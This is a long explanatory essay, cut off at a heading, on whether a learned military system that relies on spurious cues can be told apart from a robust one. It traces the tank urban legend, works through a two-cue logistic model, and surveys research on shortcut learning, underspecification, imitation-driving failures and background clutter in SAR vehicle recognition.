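# Can a safe learned military system be told apart from one that will fail in a situation nobody tested?

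## The question and the tank story behind it

Armed forces increasingly use software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Engineers give a program thousands of examples with the right answers attached, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match. Such a learned system can identify the vehicle in a radar image or steer a drone over the last stretch to its target. Its makers know which feature of the image they meant it to respond to, but it may respond to a different one. The best-known illustration of this problem is a story about tanks.

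In the usual telling, the US Army wanted a neural network (a program built from many simple connected units, whose connection strengths come from training) to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs of woods with tanks and 100 of woods without, and trained the network on half of each set. It then perfectly sorted the other half, which it had not seen. But when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. Somebody noticed that all the researchers' photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

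### A story without a source

The events in the tank story probably never happened. For *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen collected as many versions as he could find and followed their citations, but found no primary source. The versions that cite anything cite fairly recent books.

The versions also disagree on the details. In 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote that the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, reversed the weather in 2008. In one textbook, the photographer took the tank pictures in the morning and the empty ones after lunch, and the network distinguished them by the angle of the shadows. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. In other versions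 the task is to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood ones, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War.

The 1992 article is the earliest printed version in Branwen's collection, though Hubert Dreyfus seems to have told the story on television in 1991. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the programmer Jeff Kaufman noted that the article calls the story a "legend", while a 1992 book by Dreyfus repeats it almost word for word without that warning. Kaufman concluded that someone had probably made the story up to illustrate a point. He had assumed that the events, if real, could only date from the 1980s, but he corrected this in 2017 after a reader sent him a much older paper.

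That paper was *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964). Laveen Kanal and Randall, who worked at the Philco Corporation, applied a two-level classifier to aerial photographs. The first level made decisions about local patches of the image, and the second combined them. In a 1991 foreword that Branwen quotes, Kanal recalled that the method did well enough on a project to recognise tanks that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. He wrote that the promised money then went to a group working on a rival optical technique. Kanal mentions no failure. Branwen adds that Philco's engineers processed their images with an operation that picks out edges and discards absolute brightness, which would have left a classifier little chance of learning to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

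The weather detail in the tank story may have come from an audience member's remark. In an email that Yudkowsky posted under *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin said that the story began with him. Some fifty years earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about a "random net" that could detect tanks. At the end, he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the net had merely learned to tell bright from dim. Fredkin reported no test of this. In Branwen's reconstruction, the talk was about the Philco work, people came to repeat Fredkin's suggestion as fact, and secrecy kept the engineers from correcting them.

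The reconstruction is good but has one or two weak points. "Random net" is an odd description of Philco's design, since Kanal and his colleagues set its weights by statistical estimation. Branwen also argues that a real failure in some other Army programme would have left spin-offs or declassified reports by now. But O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, found in declassified CIA files that the US National Photographic Interpretation Center had spent 1963 to 1966 trying to turn the Perceptron, an early learning machine, into a tool for its photo-interpreters. Nobody had published a record of this secret work, on almost exactly the same subject, for more than half a century. The lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence against the story than Branwen suggests, though that doesn't make the story true.

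A real experiment from those years is more instructive than the tank story. The CIA's released papers include a contractor's final report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966). The contractor trained a recogniser to separate images of tanks from natural terrain and other man-made objects, then tested it on images outside the training set. It got 88.9% of the tanks right, 61.4% of the backgrounds, and 84.3% overall. Those figures imply that about five in six test images showed a tank, so a machine that answered "tank" every time would have scored roughly 83%. In an appendix, the contractor complained that companies seemed to choose test photographs to suit their own devices, "since good results promote any program". It asked for the right remedy, a shared library of film covering changes of season, environment, scale and film quality.

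Branwen accepts that networks do pick up accidents of data collection, which he calls dataset bias. In one of his examples, students of the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich photographed 54 classes of insect in alcohol, one class at a time. The classifier relied on the bubbles, which differed from day to day, and ignored the insects. Branwen objects to the scale of the fault in the tank story. Engineers now routinely standardise brightness and vary it at random during training, and they often start from a network already trained on a million varied pictures. A map of the influential pixels, which is how Dietterich caught the bubbles, would also reveal a network that ignored the tank. Branwen cites a 2011 comparison of image collections in which a car recogniser's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when it moved from one collection to another, a real loss but far from a collapse. He also thinks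 the problem tends to limit itself, because mistakes in use become new training examples.

Most of this is evidence against a network learning to measure average brightness, but it is weaker evidence against a network learning subtler accidental patterns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that even very large collections contain systematic biases that a network can exploit. A military case has been measured in radar images of vehicles, and *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reproduces it with a modern network. The self-correction that Branwen describes also requires someone to see the mistakes and time to retrain. An internet company has both every day, but when a weapon first meets snow in combat, there may be nobody to see its mistakes and no time to retrain it.

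### What training rewards and what a test measures

A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds in an example, calculates the loss (a score for how far the output is from the correct label), and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It goes through the whole training set many times. In ordinary training of this kind, the loss is calculated only from the answers and the labels, so a correct answer gets the same loss whether it depends on the tank or on the sky above it.

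The development data are everything the makers use to train, tune and check a system before they hand it over. Usually they split the data at random and keep one part back for a held-out test. This guards against overfitting, where a network has only memorised its training pictures. The 100 photographs in the vault served that purpose, but they could not reveal that the network was relying on the weather, because they had the same weather as the training pictures. Branwen points out that some tellers of the story confuse the two problems. In their versions the network fails on the photographs kept back, which would be overfitting, and an ordinary held-out test catches that.

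A cue is the input feature that a network's decision depends on. A shortcut is an unintended cue that predicts the right answer in the development data but may not do so elsewhere. The term comes from Geirhos and colleagues, and recent work such as *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still uses it in much the same sense.

As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It easily handled new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers stopped matching shapes to corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on pictures with the same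 layout can't show which rule a network follows, and nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended one.

Breaking the link between shape and corner is a small distribution shift, a change between the conditions in the development data and those in use. For a military system, the change may be a new season, a different camera, fresh paint or a decoy. A shift does damage only if it disturbs the cue the system relies on. A change of weather, for example, could harm a network that used weather to identify tanks, but not one that recognised the tanks themselves. The operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which an armed force, under its approval rules, permits a system's use. It may specify vehicle types, a sensor and ranges, and perhaps exclude snow.

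### Two systems with one record

The question matters most for a few kinds of equipment. Automatic target recognition software names the type of object in a radar or camera image. Terminal guidance takes over a drone's final approach, tracking the target in the camera image and steering towards it, which is useful when jamming has cut the operator's radio link. Staff officers also use tools that search imagery and reports and propose targets for them to consider. Researchers have studied shortcuts more for some of these uses than for others. *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) describes the effect of shortcuts on detecting small moving targets in infrared video as largely unexplored.

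Suppose two learned systems, A and B, come from the same development data and have the same test record. In some condition that neither the data nor the tests contained, A keeps working but B fails. What evidence, available before anyone uses them, would distinguish A from B?

In symbols, let $P$ stand for the conditions in the development data and $Q$ for the new condition, and write $R_P(f)$ for the average loss of a system $f$ on inputs drawn from $P$. A held-out test estimates $R_P$. The difficulty is that

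$$R_P(A) \approx R_P(B), \qquad R_Q(A) \ll R_Q(B),$$

and that the evaluators have no examples from $Q$, or have not thought of $Q$ at all. In practice they seldom have a pair to compare. They have one system and a good record, and they want to know whether it is an A or a B.

Such pairs exist. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) took production-grade networks for photographs, medical images, language and health records, and trained each kind repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Performance on held-out data stayed essentially the same, but the networks performed differently on stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour with specially chosen inputs. If the data had forced them all into one shortcut, they should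 all have shown the same defect. The same procedure and data can therefore produce A in one training run and B in another.

Adding one unfamiliar condition to the test programme does not solve the problem either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that a system may do well on shifted data by accident while still relying on a hidden assumption that fails elsewhere.

### What "safe" has to mean

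No recogniser is right every time, so a claim that A is safe has to name the conditions it covers, the kind of failure and how often that failure may occur. The kind of failure matters because reducing one often increases another. In a second set of experiments, the 1966 contractor's recogniser missed 23.1% of targets and raised false alarms on 36.8% of the images without targets. The contractor noted that reducing misses would increase false alarms. It thought a miss was much the worse error for people searching film for missiles in Cuba. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, a false alarm can be worse, because it may lead the weapon to strike a bus.

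The error rate also has to be stated for a particular condition. A recogniser might get one image in 200 wrong in ordinary weather and half the images wrong in snow. If one test image in a thousand has snow in it, the overall error rate rises from 0.5% to about 0.55%, and nobody looking at the total would notice. If no test image has snow in it, the overall rate stays at 0.5%.

B's defect is a latent failure, a fault that is already in the system but shows only under a particular condition. Weapons also fail in more familiar ways, which have different remedies. Random errors, caused by an awkward angle or a patch of glare, scatter across the inputs at about the rate measured in the held-out test, as long as conditions stay the same. Commanders can allow for them, and a second look from another position often corrects them. A mechanical fault, such as a cracked lens, affects only one unit,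 and maintenance can find it. With stale input data, the software works correctly but uses outdated information, such as a target list that still shows a building as a headquarters after it has become a school. Updating the list fixes this, but retraining the network would not.

A latent failure like B's is in the weights, so every copy of the software has it. A second look in the same conditions will repeat the error, and a mechanic will find nothing wrong. When the first snow falls along a whole front overnight, every copy there can start failing the next morning.

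## How a network learns the wrong cue and still scores well

Ordinary training can put System B's fault into its weights, even when the code has no bugs and the labels are correct. A model with two weights shows how this happens and is small enough to work through by hand.

### Two cues and two weights

Each picture has a label $y$, which is +1 if there is a tank in it and −1 if there is none. Suppose some earlier software has reduced the picture to two numbers. The vehicle cue $x_1$ measures how much the object in the middle looks like a tank. The background cue $x_2$ measures something about the ground, such as churned mud. In the development data both cues match the label perfectly, but the background signal is three times as strong:

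$$x_1 = y, \qquad x_2 = 3y.$$

The model is logistic regression, about the simplest learned classifier there is. It multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results to get a score, $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. A positive score means "tank". The loss on one picture is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. In gradient descent, the usual training procedure, one step of size $\eta$ on one picture changes each weight by

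$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{ys}}\,y\,x_i .$$

In every picture $yx_1 = 1$ and $yx_2 = 3$, so each step adds three times as much to $w_2$ as to $w_1$. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 1 to 3 throughout training. For simple arithmetic, the table uses weights of 1 and 3 and compares them with weights of 1 and 0, which ignore the background. It gives the scores for a picture of a tank. For a picture without one, every sign flips.

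| Condition | Weights (1, 3) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the development data | 1 + 9 = 10, right | 1, right |
| Background reversed | 1 − 9 = −8, wrong | 1, right |
| Background blanked | 1, right | 1, right |
| Vehicle removed | 9, still "tank" | 0, no answer |

Both models get 100% on held-out data. On pictures with the backgrounds swapped, so that the tanks stand on clean ground and the mud is empty, the first model gets every picture wrong and the second gets every picture right.

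Removing the vehicle from the images shows that the first model relies on the background, because its score hardly drops. Researchers have also run this background-only control on radar images by masking out the vehicle. Blanking the background doesn't reveal the problem. The model's vehicle weight is small but has the right sign, so with the background gone, that weight is enough to produce the right answer.

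Longer training on the same pictures would not help. The loss depends on the weights only through the sum $w_1 + 3w_2$, so weights of (10, 0) have the same loss as (1, 3) on every picture. Gradient descent arrives at (1, 3) because those are the closest weights to its starting point of zero that produce a score of 10. If the background cue is $k$ times as strong as the vehicle cue, the score after a reversal is $1 - k^2$, which is negative whenever $k$ is greater than 1.

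Geirhos and colleagues describe nested groups of decision rules. Of all possible rules, some fit the training examples, some of those also pass a held-out test, and a smaller group still works when conditions change. Shortcuts, such as sorting stars from moons by their position, pass the held-out test but fail when conditions change. They add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken that shortcut, because its design rules out position as a cue. But a designer has to know beforehand that position is irrelevant, and it is much harder to design a network that can't respond to mud.

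### Why the easy cue tends to win

Real cues are noisier than these, and a real network has to extract them from pixels. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how reliably a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In their generated data, the intended cue was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut cue was usually less reliable but much stronger. When they made the shortcut 64 times as strong, networks relied on it too heavily even though it was right only 85% of the time. Adding layers made this bias worse.

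Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models, which have no hidden layers, were nearly unbiased. This result differs from the two-cue example because they gave each cue some noise of its own, so there was one best way to weight the two, and a linear model could find it whatever the cues' strengths. In the two-cue example, the cues are perfect copies of each other, so countless weightings are equally good and the cues' strengths determine which one the model learns. The example therefore explains only cases where no single weighting is best. The finding about deeper networks is more worrying, because they can rely on the easy cue even when it is the worse one.

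The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both hinted at the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable guide. With photographs of birds on land or water, reducing the area of the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in the wrong setting. If area matters this much, aerial pictures are a bad case, because the vehicle may fill only a small part of the frame.

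Networks also rely on some cues more than others for reasons unrelated to area. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and the networks still relied on certain cues over others. Far more of the possible weight settings depended on those cues, which the researchers attributed to the cues being simpler to describe. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that, in tasks where the useful information is in fine texture, networks relied on a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

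*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how this happens, at least for a small network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone, while a third input matches the label in nearly all the examples. That third input reduces the loss on its own, so its influence grows exponentially from early in training. Soon the network answers the common examples confidently and their loss almost disappears, so further training changes little and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy ends near 100% on the examples where the shortcut holds and near 0% on the others. Without the shortcut, the same number of examples would have been enough for the network to learn the true rule.

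The proof covers an extreme case, in which the share of contrary examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

### The same recipe, fifty times

The two-cue model starts with its weights at zero and always ends with the same weights. A large network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order, and this randomness can affect which cues it uses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data.

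*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an image experiment with fifty trained copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, that differed only in the random seed. The copies were then stress-tested on photographs that were pixelated, blurred, or altered in contrast or brightness. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than on ordinary photographs. A good result on one kind of damage was also a poor guide to results on the others, so an engineer who picked the best copy on blurred pictures might have picked a bad one for pixelated pictures.

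The team found a similar pattern when it took a larger model, already trained on 300 million images, and varied the seed only in fine-tuning, the last stage of training, which adapts the model to a particular task. The pattern also appeared in networks that detect diabetic eye disease when the team tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. In a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, the seed changed the cue itself, affecting how much the predictions depended on the patient's physiology and how much on the hospital's own operations.

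These experiments also show that engineers who get a B can try another seed, which takes only more computing time. But they need a test that can tell a B from an A.

### The car that would not restart

A system that steers can learn another kind of shortcut because its actions affect its next input, which a classifier's answers usually don't. The best-known case comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to act by copying recordings of an expert.

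Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to drive in a simulator using the camera image, the car's current speed and a route command such as "turn left". In the training recordings, a stationary car almost always stayed stationary in the next frame, because it waited at a red light for many frames and pulled away in only one or two. Low speed therefore predicted "no throttle" very well. The trained car stopped correctly but then often stayed where it was. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

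A network that receives several recent frames can take the same shortcut by working out its last action from them and repeating it. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) calls this the copycat shortcut. An expert's actions hardly change from one frame to the next, so copying gives a low loss on both the training and the held-out recordings. But a car that has stopped at a red light then stays stopped when the light turns green, because the network repeats its last action. The extra frames were meant to help, for example by showing a pedestrian who has since walked behind a parked van. However, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse.

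More recordings didn't fix the problem either. Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and got their best results with 10 hours in most conditions. As the data grew, a larger share of runs failed because the car sat still. They argue that most driving is routine, so each extra hour adds many more ordinary moments than unusual ones.

One attempted repair made the same network also estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which pushed it towards using that image. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate on empty streets rose from 66% to 90%. In regular traffic it rose only from 54% to 56%, and in dense traffic from 13% to 24%. Some cars still failed to restart. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that a cruder repair, which gets the car moving by speeding it up, may make it hit things.

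The random seed mattered here as well. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with the same settings and data but different seeds. One braked too little and hit other vehicles, while the other kept stopping for no reason and ran out of time. Over twelve training runs, they estimated that the seed could change the success rate in dense traffic by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced that only to 38%.

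### Larger pretrained models

The driving experiments and the one with fifty copies are several years old, and models have since become much larger. Branwen doubts the tank story partly because such models have already been trained on a broad range of data. If that earlier training removed shortcuts, most of these findings would no longer apply to current models.

Recent work on robots suggests that large pretrained networks can also learn the wrong cue. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned one of these models, π0.5, on 500 demonstrations of picking up an object and putting it in a container. The model succeeded on 42% of fifty new layouts. In separate trials, a distracting object near the robot's wrist camera drew the robot away from its target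 68% of the time. When the gripper had closed on nothing, the robot still lifted it 82% of the time. This is the inertia problem in a much larger model, because a lift always follows a closed gripper in the successful demonstrations.

Doubling the demonstrations to 1,000 raised the success rate to 48%, but the robot still lifted an empty gripper 80% of the time. Across 36 saved versions of the models, success rate was only weakly correlated with how well a version avoided the shortcut failures (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

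Other robotics groups report the same problem. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations still often hurts imitation, and *What Matters, When?* (2026) calls visual robustness unresolved in pretrained vision-language-action models. These robots are not weapons, but a drone that steers by its camera also acts on what it has just seen, so the robot results are probably a better guide to it than tests on single photographs.

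### When varied data break the link

The two-cue model is easy to fix. If the engineers reverse the background in half of the training pictures, the two halves push the background weight equally in opposite directions, so it stays at zero and only the vehicle weight changes. Even a few reversed pictures are eventually enough in this small model. Under weights of (1, 3), each of them has a score of −8 and a large loss, and the total loss can't approach zero until $w_1$ is more than three times $w_2$. In a larger network, the correction may come too late. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof describes a case where the contrary examples are so rare that training ends with nearly all of them still misclassified.

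How much data is enough? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, which takes $L$ bits, and the corrections that the rule leaves over, which take on average $D$ extra bits for each example. With $N$ examples the total is $L + ND$. A complicated vehicle rule therefore beats a simple background rule when

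$$N > \frac{L_{\text{vehicle}} - L_{\text{background}}}{D_{\text{background}} - D_{\text{vehicle}}}.$$

Suppose the vehicle rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the background rule and saves a hundredth of a bit per picture. It gives the shorter total description once there are more than 100,000 pictures. In the two-cue example, both rules are perfect on the development data, so the saving is zero and no number of pictures is enough. Pictures from more varied places cause the background rule to make mistakes, which increases the saving and lowers the threshold.

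The theory also predicts an upper limit on how much data helps. With a very large collection, a network gains from also learning complicated signs of where each picture came from, and these may fail at a new site. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits with added colours and small watermarks, and the cues their networks used changed in the predicted order as the amount of data increased. Real networks only approximate an ideal compressor, so I would not use the formula to set the size of a military collection. The theory does explain why having a million images is poor evidence that a network has avoided shortcuts.

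The best recent evidence that variety helps comes from the second half of the robot experiment. Liu and colleagues edited distracting objects into the wrist camera's pictures without hiding the target, wrote more detailed instructions, and added recordings of random and failed movements, labelled with what the robot was actually doing. With the same number of training steps, success rose from 42% to 84%. The distracting object drew the robot away 20% of the time, down from 68%, and the robot lifted an empty gripper 24% of the time, down from 82%. With 125 demonstrations, this method matched ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000.

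In the comparison tests, adding noise and blanking out parts of the input hardly helped, with a success rate of 44%. Placing the distracting objects anywhere in the picture, including in the gripper's path, lowered success to 40%, because the recorded movement was no longer right for the edited scene. Removing the wrist camera cut the diversions to 12% but lowered success to 26%, because the robot lost useful evidence along with the shortcut.

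Editing training data cannot add situations that nobody recorded, and this limit matters for weapons. The demonstrations never showed what to do after an empty grasp, so relabelling the recordings cannot teach that recovery. Similarly, a recogniser trained only on summer pictures has no examples of vehicles in snow. Somebody has to think of snow, then photograph vehicles in it or make convincing artificial pictures of them.

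### Training against a known shortcut

Sometimes engineers know about a shortcut but can't collect the data that would keep a network from relying on it. Several training methods are meant for this situation, and each requires engineers to know or assume something about the shortcut.

PrimeNet, a method from Wen and colleagues, first makes a rough guess from the part of the input that should matter most, such as the newest frame in driving or the foreground object in a photograph. The main network then receives this guess along with the full input. Because the guess is also an easy cue, the network tends to learn to rely on it instead of the bad shortcut. PrimeNet worked better than several competing methods on image recognition, simulated robots and simulated driving.

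In a small experiment in the same paper, Wen and colleagues took two curves, one containing $x^5$ and the other $x^4$, that nearly coincide between 0 and 1. They trained networks on points from the $x^5$ curve in that range and tested them between 1 and 2, where the curves separate. A network given $x^5$ as a hint followed the $x^5$ curve with a typical error of about 0.24. A network given $x^4$ followed the $x^4$ curve just as closely and missed the $x^5$ curve by about 9, even though all its training labels came from the $x^5$ curve. Both networks had fitted the training range equally well. An engineer who is wrong about what matters can therefore use this method and teach a network a shortcut, and the held-out score won't reveal it.

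Two popular methods make assumptions about what the network has already learned. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more emphasis on those. It assumes that the network learns the shortcut first, so that the early mistakes are the examples where the shortcut fails. Deep Feature Reweighting keeps most of a trained network and retrains only its last layer, using data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned the true cue as well as the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that neither assumption had a theoretical justification. Their result supports the first, since the network in their model learns the shortcut first. It gives less support to the second, because under an extreme correlation the network hardly learns the true cue. In the two-cue example, the model makes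 no mistakes on its training pictures, so Just Train Twice has no examples to emphasize.

A newer approach changes what the network has to represent internally. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that its method loses much less performance than comparable methods when the camera position, lighting, background or sensor noise changes. These are still only the kinds of change that the researchers chose to test.

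An armed force would want a method that works on shortcuts nobody has noticed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) says its authors know of no general solution to the bias towards simple cues. It proposes training a network, identifying the main directions in its weights, and then training again with those directions blocked so that the network has to find other cues. This worked on a deliberately difficult test case, but it is not yet known whether it scales to larger networks. If it does, engineers will have more cues to choose from, but they will still need evidence from outside the development data to choose the right one.

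## Radar images of vehicles: a measured case of recognition by background

The tank story has no source, but researchers have measured a similar effect in radar images of military vehicles. The images are public, so anyone can remove the vehicle from each one, train a network on what is left, and count how many vehicles it still identifies correctly.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. A computer combines the echoes from along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them, which makes the image sharp enough to show a single vehicle. The radar works at night and through cloud, but its images don't look like photographs. Corners and flat metal plates send the pulse straight back and appear as bright points. The vehicle blocks the beam and leaves a dark shadow behind it. The surrounding grass,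 soil and trees produce a grainy echo called clutter. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person can't tell one vehicle from another in such images. A suspicious background is therefore harder to spot by eye than a cloudy sky in a photograph.

The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points. At 15° the view is mostly of the vehicle's side, and at 60° mostly of its top. The azimuth is the horizontal angle of the view, measured from the direction the vehicle faces. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that even a small change in either angle may alter which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly.

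More than half of all studies in the field still rely on one collection of images, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Two US defence research agencies recorded it between 1995 and 1997 for a programme called Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition, or MSTAR. The commonly used public part covers ten types of military vehicle: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and then names the vehicles in images taken at 15°. Networks now score about 99%. *ATRNet-STAR* also reports that most of the public images come from one grassy location.

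### Early warnings

The first warnings came within a decade. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* recounts that Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well by using background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against expecting MSTAR scores in real conditions. The simplest explanation for the identical clutter is that each vehicle stayed in place while the aircraft flew past at both angles, so the same patch of grass appears in both sets of images. The collection details that might settle this are not public.

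Later researchers tried to measure the effect. In 2018 Zhou, Wang, Bai and Hui trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified over 40% of the vehicles correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images and then blacked out parts of the test images. The network scored 98% on intact images, 27% with the vehicle blacked out, and 33% with the clutter blacked out.

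Accuracy varied widely between vehicles around those averages. From the vehicle alone, the network recognised the anti-aircraft gun 99% of the time but the BTR-70 personnel carrier only 6% of the time. From clutter alone, it recognised the BTR-70 70% of the time and trucks 97% of the time, though Belloni and colleagues suspect that "truck" may just be its default answer when it is unsure. The training images also had no black holes in them, so part of each drop in accuracy may come from the hole and not from the missing information.

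Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit for correct answers among the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Let $v$ be the network's score for the correct type when it sees only the regions named in brackets, with $T$ for the vehicle, $S$ for the shadow and $C$ for the clutter. The credit due to the clutter is

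$$\phi_C = \tfrac13\,[v(C)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac16\,[v(C,T)-v(T)] + \tfrac16\,[v(C,S)-v(S)] + \tfrac13\,[v(C,T,S)-v(T,S)],$$

which is the average gain from revealing the clutter, over the six possible orders of revealing three regions. In eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest share also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%, so choosing a network by its score would have meant choosing the one that depended most on the ground.

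Part of the cue was the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground, which differed from one vehicle type to another in much the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomised this contrast, the clutter contributed proportionally less to the networks' decisions, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (2023), Geng, Xu and colleagues found a brightness cue in the JPEG copies of MSTAR that many researchers download. At 30°, the ground around the BRDM-2 personnel carrier is much brighter in these copies than the ground around the howitzer. A network trained on them scored 97.2%, but it scored only 65.3% on test images made from the raw data with balanced contrast. Training on balanced images raised the score to 88.5%, so the vehicles could be recognised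 without the brightness cue, though less accurately. The case resembles Marvin Minsky's version of the tank story, with its two rolls of film.

One study, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), disagrees. It concluded from heat maps of influential pixels that clutter plays no role, but this is hard to reconcile with the masking results.

### Taking the vehicle out

The problem was well known by 2020, when *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) listed background correlation first among MSTAR's faults. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology then built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. Eight people spent six months recording 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle with a radar on a drone. They recorded at four depression angles in a city, at a factory, in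 woodland, and on sandstone and bare soil. The vehicles are not always centred in the image.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Mousa Shaya tested whether the newer data and a modern network had removed the shortcut. Shaya took ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained separate copies on different versions of the images, with three random seeds for each version. One version kept the whole image, another covered the vehicle with a black square to leave only the background, and another kept only the area that the square had covered.

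A final group was given only a map of where the square had been, with no radar image. This mask-position control was necessary because the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre. If buses tended to sit nearer the edge, for example, the square's position would help identify them. Shaya also used the same size of square for every vehicle in a test, so that its size could not reveal the vehicle's length.

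| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR background test, the square hid the vehicle and everything around it except a frame 16 pixels wide, yet the network still correctly identified 73.3% of the vehicles. Belloni and colleagues had suggested that such results could come from the vehicle itself, because radar pulses that bounce between vehicle and ground can leave traces of the vehicle's shape in the clutter beside it. But a much smaller square, which left more of the nearby clutter visible, gave almost the same score, 74.9%, so the information isn't concentrated next to the vehicle.

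The 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR is 25 times the rate of guessing, probably partly because the images were split at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A random split can put near-duplicates showing the same patch of ground in both sets, even when the images were recorded in five scenes.

These scores measure how much the background reveals about the vehicle, not how much a network trained on whole images depends on the background. The background-only network had nothing else to learn from. The vehicle alone gives 98.5% on MSTAR, so each cue is highly informative by itself, much as in the two-cue model. The score on whole images therefore can't show how a network combines them. Evidence of dependence has to come from networks trained on whole images, such as those Li and colleagues examined, or from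 a test where the background changes.

### When the scene changes

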